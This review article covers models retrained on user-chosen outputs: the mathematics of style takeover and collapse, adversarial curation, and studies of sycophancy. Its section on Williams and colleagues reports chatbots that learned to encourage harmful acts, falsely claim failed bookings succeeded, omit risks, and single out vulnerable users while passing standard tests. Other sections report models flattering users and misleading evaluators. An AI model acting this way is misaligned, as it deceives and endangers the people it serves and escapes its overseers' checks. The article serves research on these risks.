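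$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,H_t(x),\qquad H_t(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{r(x_j)}}\right]$$

where the rivals x_j come from the same model. The factor H rises with the output's reward. Outputs with H above 1 become more common, and the rest become rarer. H is always below K, so with two candidates per choice no output can more than double its share in one round.

With very many candidates, the rivals' total is almost the same every time, and the factor simplifies to

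$$H_t(x)=\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round then multiplies every probability by e^{r(x)} and rescales, so after t rounds p_t(x) is proportional to p_0(x)e^{t·r(x)}. Reward training with a KL penalty of weight β gives a distribution proportional to p_0(x)e^{r(x)/β}, so the two match when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of retraining on chosen outputs have the same effect as reward training with a penalty weight of 0.1. The equivalent weight falls with every round of retraining, without any developer deciding to lower it.

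The same formula shows why rewards climb:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^r]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^r)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}$$

Each round of retraining raises the average of e^r, where r is the reward, in proportion to the variance of e^r. For a finite number of candidates K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain is at least (K−1)/K times the variance, divided by e^{r*}, where r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. The average can't exceed e^{r*}, so the sum of the gains is finite and the variance must shrink to zero. Eventually, almost every output earns the highest reward.

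Outputs can still differ when the variance in reward is zero. If several outputs tie for the top reward, the model keeps producing all of them, in the same relative proportions as the first model. But exact ties are probably rare, and any lasting difference in reward eventually eliminates the lower-scoring output. In this idealized version, retraining also can't add outputs that the first model couldn't produce, because an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

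### Two styles

Suppose a generator draws in two styles, A and B, half the time each. Users see two pictures and, when the styles differ, choose A 60% of the time. If p is the current share of A, both pictures are in style A with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1−p). The next share is

$$p'=p^2+0.6\times 2p(1-p)=p+0.2\,p(1-p)$$

This gives 55% after one round, about 74% after five and 89% after ten. By then, about four pairs in five contain two A's, so most users have no choice of style, even if they would still pick B 40% of the time when offered both.

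The table also shows a case with very many candidates, where the odds of A grow by 50% each round, and a case where the developer mixes in reference data that is always half A and half B.

| Setting | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, chosen pictures only | 55% | 74% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| Very many candidates, chosen pictures only | 60% | 88% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
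| Pairs, 10% reference data | 54.5% | 68% | 75% | 79% | 79% |
| Pairs, 50% reference data | 52.5% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

A 60–40 preference thus becomes a near-monopoly through amplification alone.

### Collapse with and without selection

If users don't choose at all (K = 1), H is always 1 and the equation predicts no change. Real models still deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on their own unselected outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) summarizes this research. Shumailov and colleagues found that rare kinds of output disappear and that the damage can be irreversible. Alemohammad and colleagues found that quality and variety decline without enough fresh real data.

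The equation doesn't account for this because it assumes unlimited samples and perfect training. In the two-style example, suppose users have no preference and each training set contains 100 pictures. Chance alone typically moves A's share by about five percentage points in the first round, as much as the 60% preference does. With 10,000 pictures, chance moves it by about half a point. Chance can move the share in either direction, but a style whose share reaches zero can't come back.

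Selection pushes in the same direction every round, however large the dataset. A developer can guard against chance losses by collecting more outputs, but a larger set of chosen outputs only makes the winner more predictable. Selection can also help when users reject blurred or broken pictures, because this removes some of the errors that would otherwise build up. Ferbach and colleagues cite several studies in which adding selected synthetic data improved a model.

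One experiment tested the mathematics on a trained model using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and a selection process kept 2,500 for retraining. An image classifier took the place of the user. When the reward was the classifier's estimate that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

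In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class, so no class was explicitly favoured. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier tends to be more confident about some kinds of image than others. This result is more worrying for developers because, by the same logic, users who simply want sharp pictures could make the subjects a model draws less sharply rarer in its output, even if they like all subjects equally.

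### How much reference data is enough

With half reference data, the share of A in the two-style example follows

$$p'=0.25+0.5\,[\,p+0.2\,p(1-p)\,]$$

and settles at about 55%. The chosen half keeps pushing A upward, and the reference half keeps pulling it back towards 50%. In this example any amount of reference data leads to a stable mixture, but a small amount leaves a lopsided one. With 1%, A ends up at about 98%.

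Reference data must come from outside the loop. If a developer instead mixes one part chosen pictures with nine parts unselected pictures from the same model, the share of A grows about a tenth as fast but still approaches 100%. A new web crawl isn't necessarily reference data either, since Ferbach and colleagues point to evidence that LAION-5B, a large collection of images crawled from the web, already contains generated images.

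When the developer mixes in reference data, Ferbach and colleagues prove that expected reward still rises above its starting level. They also bound how far the model can move from the reference data, provided that the reference share exceeds (K−1)/K, where K is the number of outputs the user chooses among. This threshold is one-half for pairs and three-quarters for a grid of four. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that under the same condition the loop converges to a single mixture from any starting point. In their proof, selection multiplies the gap between two models by at most K, and mixing in a reference share α multiplies it by 1−α, so the gap shrinks every round if K(1−α) is below 1.

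The half-reference example is exactly on that boundary, where neither theorem applies, but it still converges. The condition is sufficient, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens below it. It is probably much stricter than necessary. The required share of reference data rises towards 100% as the number of candidates grows, and is already over 99% with a hundred. Yet for infinitely many candidates, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence with any positive share, as long as the reference data include some of the top-rated outputs. The high requirement therefore seems to come from a limit of the proof rather than from the loop itself.

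The CIFAR-10 confidence run was much more stable when real images made up two-thirds of each training set. The classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose for a time and then levelled off. But reference data limits every change that users' choices favour, including improvements. If all users always preferred A, a training set that was half reference data would cap A's share at 75%.

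### Tastes that follow the output

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add preference drift to the loop. They describe each output by a list of features, φ(x), and the users' shared taste by a list of weights, w. The reward is the match between the two, w·φ(x), and a number τ sets how sharply users distinguish better matches from worse ones. After each retraining, taste moves towards the average features of the new model's output:

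$$w_{t+1}=(1-d)\,w_t+d\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

Here d is the speed of drift. At d = 0.01, taste moves 1% of the remaining distance each round. The direction of the drift is an assumption, and as in most of the recommender simulations, users never get bored. Wei and colleagues justify the assumption with experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions. Those experiments make some drift plausible but don't establish this formula.

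If the developer trains only on chosen outputs, each output has a possible end state in which the model produces only that output and users' taste matches it exactly. The lock-in theorem says the loop must converge to an output's end state if that output starts with a large enough share and taste starts close enough to its features. The share of all other outputs then shrinks geometrically to zero, and it shrinks faster when users choose among more candidates. As with the ties in Ferbach and colleagues' work, lock-in can fail if two outputs have identical features, because users have no basis for choosing between them.

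The theorem requires much more than the slight initial advantage that Wei and colleagues say is enough for an output to win eventually. If the outputs have completely different features, the winner must already make up more than seven-eighths of the model's output. The theorem therefore shows that an existing near-monopoly is stable, and evidence of how one arises has to come from their experiments.

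With reference data in the mix, they prove that there is a single end state, which the loop reaches from any starting point, if

$$s\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}),\quad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

where s is the share of chosen outputs in the training data. L_p limits how much selection can magnify a difference between two models, and L_w how much it can magnify a difference between two tastes. The extra term for taste means that drift makes the guarantee harder to obtain. But even if τ is almost zero and users choose practically at random, the condition requires more than five-sixths reference data. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, chosen outputs would have to be fewer than one in ten billion.

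In those experiments, a CIFAR-10 generator made 10,000 images per round, and a classifier-based selection rule kept 5,000. When the model trained only on the chosen images and users initially wanted airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% by round 20. If users initially wanted cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the training data came from the original, evenly balanced collection, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

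These runs provide little evidence about drift. Taste moved only 1% of the way per round, and it had very little room to change because it started at the class that went on to dominate. Users with fixed tastes for airplanes or cats would have produced much the same results. When Wei and colleagues tested other drift speeds, lock-in persisted and the main change was how quickly taste moved. A better test would start with undecided users and a model that happens to produce slightly more of one class.

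The stable runs are also a weak test of the single end state. They used s = 0.1, about a billion times outside the theorem's range, so they can't directly confirm that end state. And the classes would have stayed fairly equal whatever happened to users' tastes, because if 90% of the training data is 10% airplanes, airplanes can't exceed 19% of the total even if users choose nothing else.

A developer can apply that arithmetic by filling the reference data with whatever users neglect. Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% of the output or more, while users preferred airplanes. An evenly balanced reference set making up half the training data left all four classes below 8%. A set designed for the purpose met the target while making up only a third of the training data, at about two-thirds of the cost of a successful balanced set that made up 80%. By their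 formula, the designed set had to consist almost entirely of the four protected classes, so it did little for the other classes users neglected. The method also requires the developer to know in advance what is worth protecting.

### Users who disagree

A 60% preference for A can mean that each user picks A 60% of the time, or that 60% of users always want A and 40% always want B. When the model is retrained on choices between pairs of outputs, the same equation describes both cases and A takes over in both, but in the second case 40% of users lose the style they wanted.

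Zhao and colleagues allow for disagreement by adding a random term, ε, to each candidate's reward. With very many candidates, the outcome depends on an average over that term:

$$Q(x)=e^{r(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\varepsilon(x)}\big]$$

Without reference data, the outputs with the highest Q take over. Q favours outputs that a few people love. If half the raters give a style a reward of 2 and the other half give it −2, its Q is about 3.8. A style that everyone gives 0.5 has a Q of only about 1.6, so it loses despite its higher average reward. For a finite number of candidates, Zhao and colleagues mostly assume that ε has the same distribution for every output. Under that assumption, disagreement doesn't affect which output wins.

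They also prove that the end state without reference data is unstable, since a tiny change in rewards can lead to a completely different one. In the two-style example, a 50.1% preference for A eventually leads to all A, while a 49.9% preference for A leads to all B. With a large enough share of reference data, a small change in rewards changes the outcome only slightly.

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) reach the more hopeful result that disagreement can preserve variety even without reference data. Their result differs because they model disagreement differently. Zhao and colleagues draw the random term separately for each candidate, as if a different person rated each picture, so nobody has a consistent taste that differs from everyone else's. Falahati and colleagues use two complete reward functions, one for each taste.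 With probability q, a chooser with the first taste judges all the candidates, and otherwise a chooser with the second taste does.

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right]$$

This version assumes very many candidates. As style A becomes rare, each remaining A picture attracts more of the choosers who want that style, and its factor rises. Choosers with a minority taste can therefore keep the style they prefer from disappearing.

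The theorem needs several conditions. The best outputs for the two tastes must not overlap, and the first model must produce some of both. All other outputs must lose ground every round, which the researchers assume rather than derive. Each group must also clearly prefer its own favourites. They measure any failure to do so by "leakage" factors κ₁ and κ₂, which approach 0 as the tastes move further apart. If the share of the first group's favourites settles down, it ends up between

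$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

When q = 0.3 and both factors are 0.135, the range is about 19% to 35%. With no leakage, a group that makes 30% of the choices gets 30% of the output. If κ₁ exceeds q, the theorem no longer rules out collapse.

The number of candidates matters a great deal here, as the two styles show. Suppose 30% of users always choose A when they can, and the other 70% always choose B. With pairs, A wins only 30% of mixed pairs and disappears. With four candidates per choice, the share of A follows

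$$p'=0.3\,[1-(1-p)^4]+0.7\,p^4$$

and settles near 12%. It approaches 30% only with a large number of candidates. In general, a minority with absolute preferences can keep its style alive only if its share of users exceeds 1/K, because otherwise too few of its members ever see the style they want. With a grid of four, that means more than a quarter of all users. Falahati and colleagues show that their factors change only slightly when K is large but finite. That gives no protection to a product that offers users two answers.

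They also connect the outcome to Nash bargaining, a standard model of how two parties with different interests might compromise. Each side compares a proposal with what it would get if negotiations failed, and the solution maximizes the product of the two gains. Here, failure means that the other group's favourites make up the entire output. If a is the share of the first group's favourites, that group's gain is proportional to a and the other group's to 1−a. Weighting each by the group's influence gives

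$$a^{q}(1-a)^{1-q}$$

which is largest at a = q. The loop reaches this compromise when there is no leakage and each group values all its own favourites about equally. Calling it fair depends on whether q is fair. If heavy users make most of the choices, they count for more in the bargain, and a developer who samples the groups can set q at will.

The CIFAR-10 results are less encouraging than the theorem. Falahati and colleagues rewarded two different classes and used entropy to measure how evenly the output was spread over all ten. A 30–70 split between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61. With q = 0.3, the final entropy was 0.036, about the same as with a single preference, so the minority's class had almost vanished. Entropy was 0.79 at q = 0.4 and 1.10 at q = 0.5. The theorem assumes perfect retraining and very many candidates, and the experiment met neither condition. Balanced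 preferences preserved much more diversity, and increasing their number from two to five raised entropy to 1.69 and brought the images closer to real ones by a standard measure.

They also retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with two groups that preferred answers of different lengths. The further apart the two target lengths were, the more variety in length remained. In a simpler simulation, preferences that were too close together produced a single compromise. Variety is therefore less protected when users' tastes differ only in detail.

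### Malicious choosers

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. A fraction f of users choose according to a malicious reward, r̃, and the rest according to the genuine one, r. The effect on genuine users depends on the covariance of e^r and e^r̃ over the model's current output. If the covariance is zero or positive, the expected genuine reward keeps rising; a positive covariance means that malicious users still tend to pick outputs that genuine users like. If the covariance is negative, the expected reward is no longer guaranteed to rise, and it falls if the covariance is negative enough.

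In the two-style example, genuine users choose A in 60% of mixed pairs and malicious users always choose B. If f is the fraction of users who are malicious, A keeps growing only if 0.6(1−f) is more than 0.5, so f must be less than one-sixth. If genuine users chose A 90% of the time, about 44% of users would have to be malicious to stop its growth. Weaker preferences take fewer malicious users to overturn because the loop amplifies even a slight lead.

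Wei and Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiment assumed that users ranked the ten classes in a fixed order. The attack reversed the labels in the 20% of comparisons where this would do the most damage, and the loop then used a reward model to choose images. Over repeated rounds, the generator came to produce mostly the classes users liked least. When 20% of the labels were reversed at random instead, the generator still produced a reasonable share of the favourite classes, although results varied widely between runs.

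Adding real images pulled the classes back towards their original balance but didn't restore the preferences of genuine users. The two-style equations would predict this, because reference data weakens the influence of malicious and honest choices alike. Wei and Zhang's theorem for mixed data gives only a lower bound on reward, so a negative covariance removes the guarantee of improvement but doesn't prove that reward must fall.

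The attacker needs samples of the rival's output, customers with similar tastes, and enough malicious choices that get past the rival's filters. Wei and Zhang set the success rate themselves and acknowledge that a real attacker might not know it. Still, the experiment shows that a minority of well-chosen false labels can reverse the direction of a loop, at least in a small model.

### Models trained on each other's outputs

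Developers also train on outputs from other companies' models, so one model's users can influence another model. Zhang and colleagues study two models that each train on real data, unselected outputs and chosen outputs, some of which come from the other model. They prove that both models converge if the share of real data is high enough. The proof assumes that each model's training has a single best solution and that small changes in the data have limited effects. The first assumption generally fails for large neural networks.

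In a single loop, a model normally serves its own users better if its developer adds more chosen data. With two models, the added data also affects the other model, which in turn affects the first, and this returning effect may differ from the original one.

A small numerical example shows how. Suppose outputs have two features, and users care only about the first. Adding chosen data directly raises feature 1 by one unit and lowers feature 2 by one. After a trip through the other model, each unit of feature 1 adds 0.4 to feature 2, and each unit of feature 2 adds 0.4 to feature 1 and 0.8 to itself. The final changes therefore satisfy

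$$x_1=1+0.4\,x_2,\qquad x_2=-1+0.4\,x_1+0.8\,x_2$$

The solution is x₁ = −5 and x₂ = −15. The initial loss in feature 2 grows through feedback and eventually lowers feature 1 too, so the users end up worse off than before. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a smaller reversal, from a push in the right direction to a final change of −0.5. But the feedback in their example grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time it passes through both models, so the loop would never settle and their theorem wouldn't apply. The loop above does settle, so the reversal is possible.

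Their CIFAR-10 experiment used one model whose users preferred warm colours and another whose users preferred cool ones. The researchers raised the share of chosen images in the warm model's training data from 50% to 60%. This served the warm model's users better when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but worse in a setting with a larger share. The worse result is less surprising given that part of the additional chosen data came from a model with the opposite aim. A developer who buys or scrapes chosen outputs therefore needs to know who chose them and for what purpose.

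Larger networks of models can become unstable even if each model would be stable on its own. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, leave out user choice and represent any number of models as a network, with links showing which models train on which others' output. They calculate how strongly each model amplifies a disturbance in its training data. If the combined effect of amplification and links stays below a threshold, disturbances die out and the network returns to its equilibrium, if it has one. Sharing synthetic data also causes homogenization between models, rather than within one, so a user who dislikes one generator's style may find much the same style in others.

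### From CIFAR-10 to products

The image experiments replaced human choosers with classifiers or formulas, so they tested only whether an imperfectly trained model behaves roughly as the equations predict. The language experiments were also narrow. GPT-2 learned to match a word count. Zhang and colleagues used two copies of a model with half a billion parameters, one for summarizing and one for paraphrasing, and trained each only on material from the other's task. Each model's scores on its own task hardly changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether choosing helps or harms.

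Most of the CIFAR-10 generators also had no prompts. They produced a random mixture of ten classes, and selection changed the proportions. Someone who asks a commercial image generator for a cat expects a cat, even if many other users prefer airplanes. But the same equation can apply to each prompt separately, so a more realistic danger is that all the cats end up with the same pose and lighting. Zhang and colleagues' experiment on warm and cool colours is closer to this situation, because their models generated the requested class.

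How fast this could happen depends on what counts as a round. If each product update is one round, 20 rounds would take four years at OpenAI's pace of about five major GPT-4o updates a year, and about four days at Cursor's fastest schedule for its coding agent. But an update can change a model much more or much less than one round of the equation does, because developers combine user choices with other data, safety training and tests before release.

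When preferences stay the same, the effect of repeated updates depends on which model each update starts from. If a developer always returns to the same base model and applies the same KL penalty, repeating the process has no further effect. If each version starts from the previous one and the penalty measures distance from that version, then after n updates the probability of output x is proportional to p_0(x)e^{n·r(x)/β}, where p_0 is the original model's distribution, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The preference therefore compounds, even if each version differs only slightly from the one before.

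## Controlled experiments on what people choose and what models learn from it

The equations for retrained generators are based on assumptions about what users choose. Experiments with people can show which answers users favour, and training experiments can show what a language model learns from a given pattern of choices. Outside live products, nobody seems to have run the full cycle of choice and retraining with real people for more than one round, so the evidence comes from separate studies of its parts.

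### Flattery and the people who rate it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models side with the user. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole where the community had ruled against the poster, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They took the poster's side in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, these rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which made up less than a third of a typical model's answers.

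The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their own fault, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. After affirming replies, people felt more in the right, by one to two points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or make amends, by half a point to a point and a half. The live chats, the most realistic of the three experiments, had the smallest effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received affirming replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

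Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were more inclined to return to it. This looks like distortion, since a thumbs-up after such a conversation would reward an answer that made the user less likely to repair a relationship.

Cheng and colleagues tested only the first step of the loop, how users react to outputs, and assumed that developers would train on those reactions. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, flattering or disapproving, so nobody chose between them. The researchers had no neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference in reactions may come from dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery.

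Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot, using a second model call to remove validating language. They had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and pick the one they would most like to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

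Flattery kept its appeal over three weeks in another study by Ibrahim and colleagues. A paid participant's choice after three turns couldn't establish this, because a regular user might tire of constant praise or stop believing it within a month. The study had 1,364 participants, and those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than those with the neutral one, and this gap widened over time. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

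But the researchers paid these participants too, with a bonus for finishing every session, so the study can't show who would have come back unpaid. This matters for a feedback loop because people who stop using a product stop adding to its training data. If users who dislike flattery leave first, the remaining users' reactions will favour it more. If flattered users get bored and leave, the remaining reactions could favour it less. The chatbots also stayed the same throughout the study, so participants' reactions didn't change what anyone saw later.

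### How much agreement preference data rewards

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset used to train reward models, in which paid workers had picked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices. The statistical model was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as good as a much larger reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer workers chose, and they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

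Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. For 266 common misconceptions, they compared a convincing sycophantic answer, which agreed with the user's mistake, with an answer that corrected it. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

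Optimizing answers against this reward model had mixed results. Some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but when the researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, two of the three forms they measured fell. Human choices can therefore teach a reward model to favour agreement, but optimizing answers against its scores does not always increase sycophancy.

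Agreement is also often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets. They looked at how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred |
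|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and note that it was often largest where the user was right. That weakens the claim that people simply reward flattery. But even a weak preference can let one style take over in a feedback loop. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% preference that led to a takeover in the two-style example. The comparison is rough, since agreeable answers may also win for other reasons, and developers don't train on these choices alone.

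The differences between datasets matter more for products. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points in hh-rlhf and a slightly negative margin in Community Alignment. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters most resemble ordinary users giving a thumbs-up, and they rewarded agreement most in the cases where it probably did the most harm.

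### Models trained on real people's ratings

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on preference data makes models more sycophantic, as it should if the data rewards agreement, and found no consistent increase. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3), using the copies that developers had released after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Before preference training, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have afterwards, mostly because of pretraining and the training on example conversations that followed.

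This is good evidence against blaming sycophancy on preference training in general. It is weaker evidence about feedback loops, because each model went through its developer's ordinary preference training, not repeated rounds of training on user reactions.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the loop with real people. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models in 2023. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a separate profile for each person. Two years after the original ratings, 530 of the same people talked with both trained versions, as well as the original model and a model prompted with their personal details, without knowing which was which.

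People preferred the two trained versions, and the personal profiles added little. The trained versions were more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The study covers one full turn of the loop, from choices to a new model to new choices, and the model moved in the direction Cheng and colleagues feared. Kirk and colleagues did not train another model on the new ratings, so the study can't show whether the change would have continued. It also doesn't separate the appeal of flattery from that of the model's other changes.

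### Training on users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users, because it would be unethical to let a chatbot encourage real people to take drugs in order to study their ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds. In each round, the latest model talked with simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with the best and worst reactions. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions without needing pairs of answers.

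They built four environments in which honest or careful answers earned lower ratings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs or stealing. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In travel booking, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
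- In advice conversations, users were undecided about a risky act and enjoyed it if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, users revealed their opinions in their questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The starting model had safety training and behaved well in most of these situations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

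At first, every simulated user gave feedback of this kind, which is plausible for a hidden booking error but not for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rewarded sound advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The descriptions of the users in this group suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in their conversations while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

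The other 98% of users probably didn't prevent this because, unlike in the two-style example, users didn't all draw from one shared output. A chatbot that can recognize vulnerable users from the conversation can answer them differently, so the majority's ratings hardly affect what the minority receives. The same ability lets a chatbot serve people with unusual but harmless tastes.

Two kinds of safeguard did poorly:

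| Safeguard | What Williams and colleagues did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continued safety training | Mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of each round's training set | Harmful behaviour fell little; scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests improved |
| Filtering by another model | Had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, using several sets of instructions | Often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere |

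In the booking environment, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, which the filter could catch, but led it to ask users whether they really wanted to travel instead. In the therapy environment, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed.

When 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model also scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. This makes sense if the tests include no one like the vulnerable users. A developer who relied on these scores could release the model believing the training had done no harm.

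Williams and colleagues assumed that some users give exploitable feedback and tested what training does with it. They argue that the simulation need not represent typical users because a small fraction of such users is enough. That is a fair reply to the objection that most people would reject such advice, but the vulnerable users also have to reveal themselves in the conversation and rate the answers before they regret acting on them. Williams and colleagues also cite work by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on human feedback produced models that misled real evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct. That work supports the general mechanism, but it isn't evidence that models target vulnerable people.

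The experiment dates from November 2024 and used models that are old and small by current standards. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Kirk and colleagues found that training on real ratings increased sycophancy, but they didn't check whether the models deceived users or targeted a vulnerable minority.

In their study, GPT-4o also played each of the human participants in a copy of the experiment. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as people did, but they predicted a person's judgements much less accurately than that person's own repeated judgements did. They also chose different topics, varied less than real people, and reacted differently as conversations went on. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for comparing two models, but they are much less reliable for predicting how thousands of different users will react to each new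 version.

### Beliefs that return to their source

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study what happens when users and a model learn from each other. They look at beliefs rather than tastes, so a group can converge on a view that is wrong. They define "lock-in" as one belief becoming dominant and staying dominant while the alternatives fade.

The analysis starts with a mathematical model in which N−1 users and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each makes independent, noisy measurements. In every round, the AI adds the users' estimates to its own evidence, giving each a trust weight of λ₁, and each user adds the AI's estimate to their own evidence with a weight of λ₂. The users treat the AI as an independent source and don't realize that its estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence again, become more confident, and pass that confidence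 back to the AI.

One trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies this borrowed confidence by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If the result is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early measurement errors never average out. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of converging on the right answer. With 100 users, trust weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to push the result above 1.

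The condition looks easy to meet because the AI adds up its users' confidence. If the AI averages their confidence instead, λ₁ becomes 1/(N−1) and the expression reduces to λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person may shrink as a group grows, so having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

Their simulation uses language instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, plays 100 people with different opinions on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for the young. It also plays an authority that reads all their opinions and sends back a summary. The simulated people then revise their views according to how much the researchers told them to trust the authority. On all four topics, opinions ended up tightly clustered near one end of the scale.

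This simulation tests whether opinions converge when they pass repeatedly through a trusted summary. It assumes that people trust the summary. It doesn't test retraining, because the authority is only given the group's latest opinions and its parameters never change. The same language model simulates everyone, so the agreement may partly come from its own leanings. The simulated people also receive no new evidence about the topic, which in the mathematical model is the only thing that moves beliefs back toward the truth.

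Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. They then checked whether the trend in variety changed on the dates when the site switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Newer versions had presumably learned from more recent human data, so a downward turn would fit a feedback loop.

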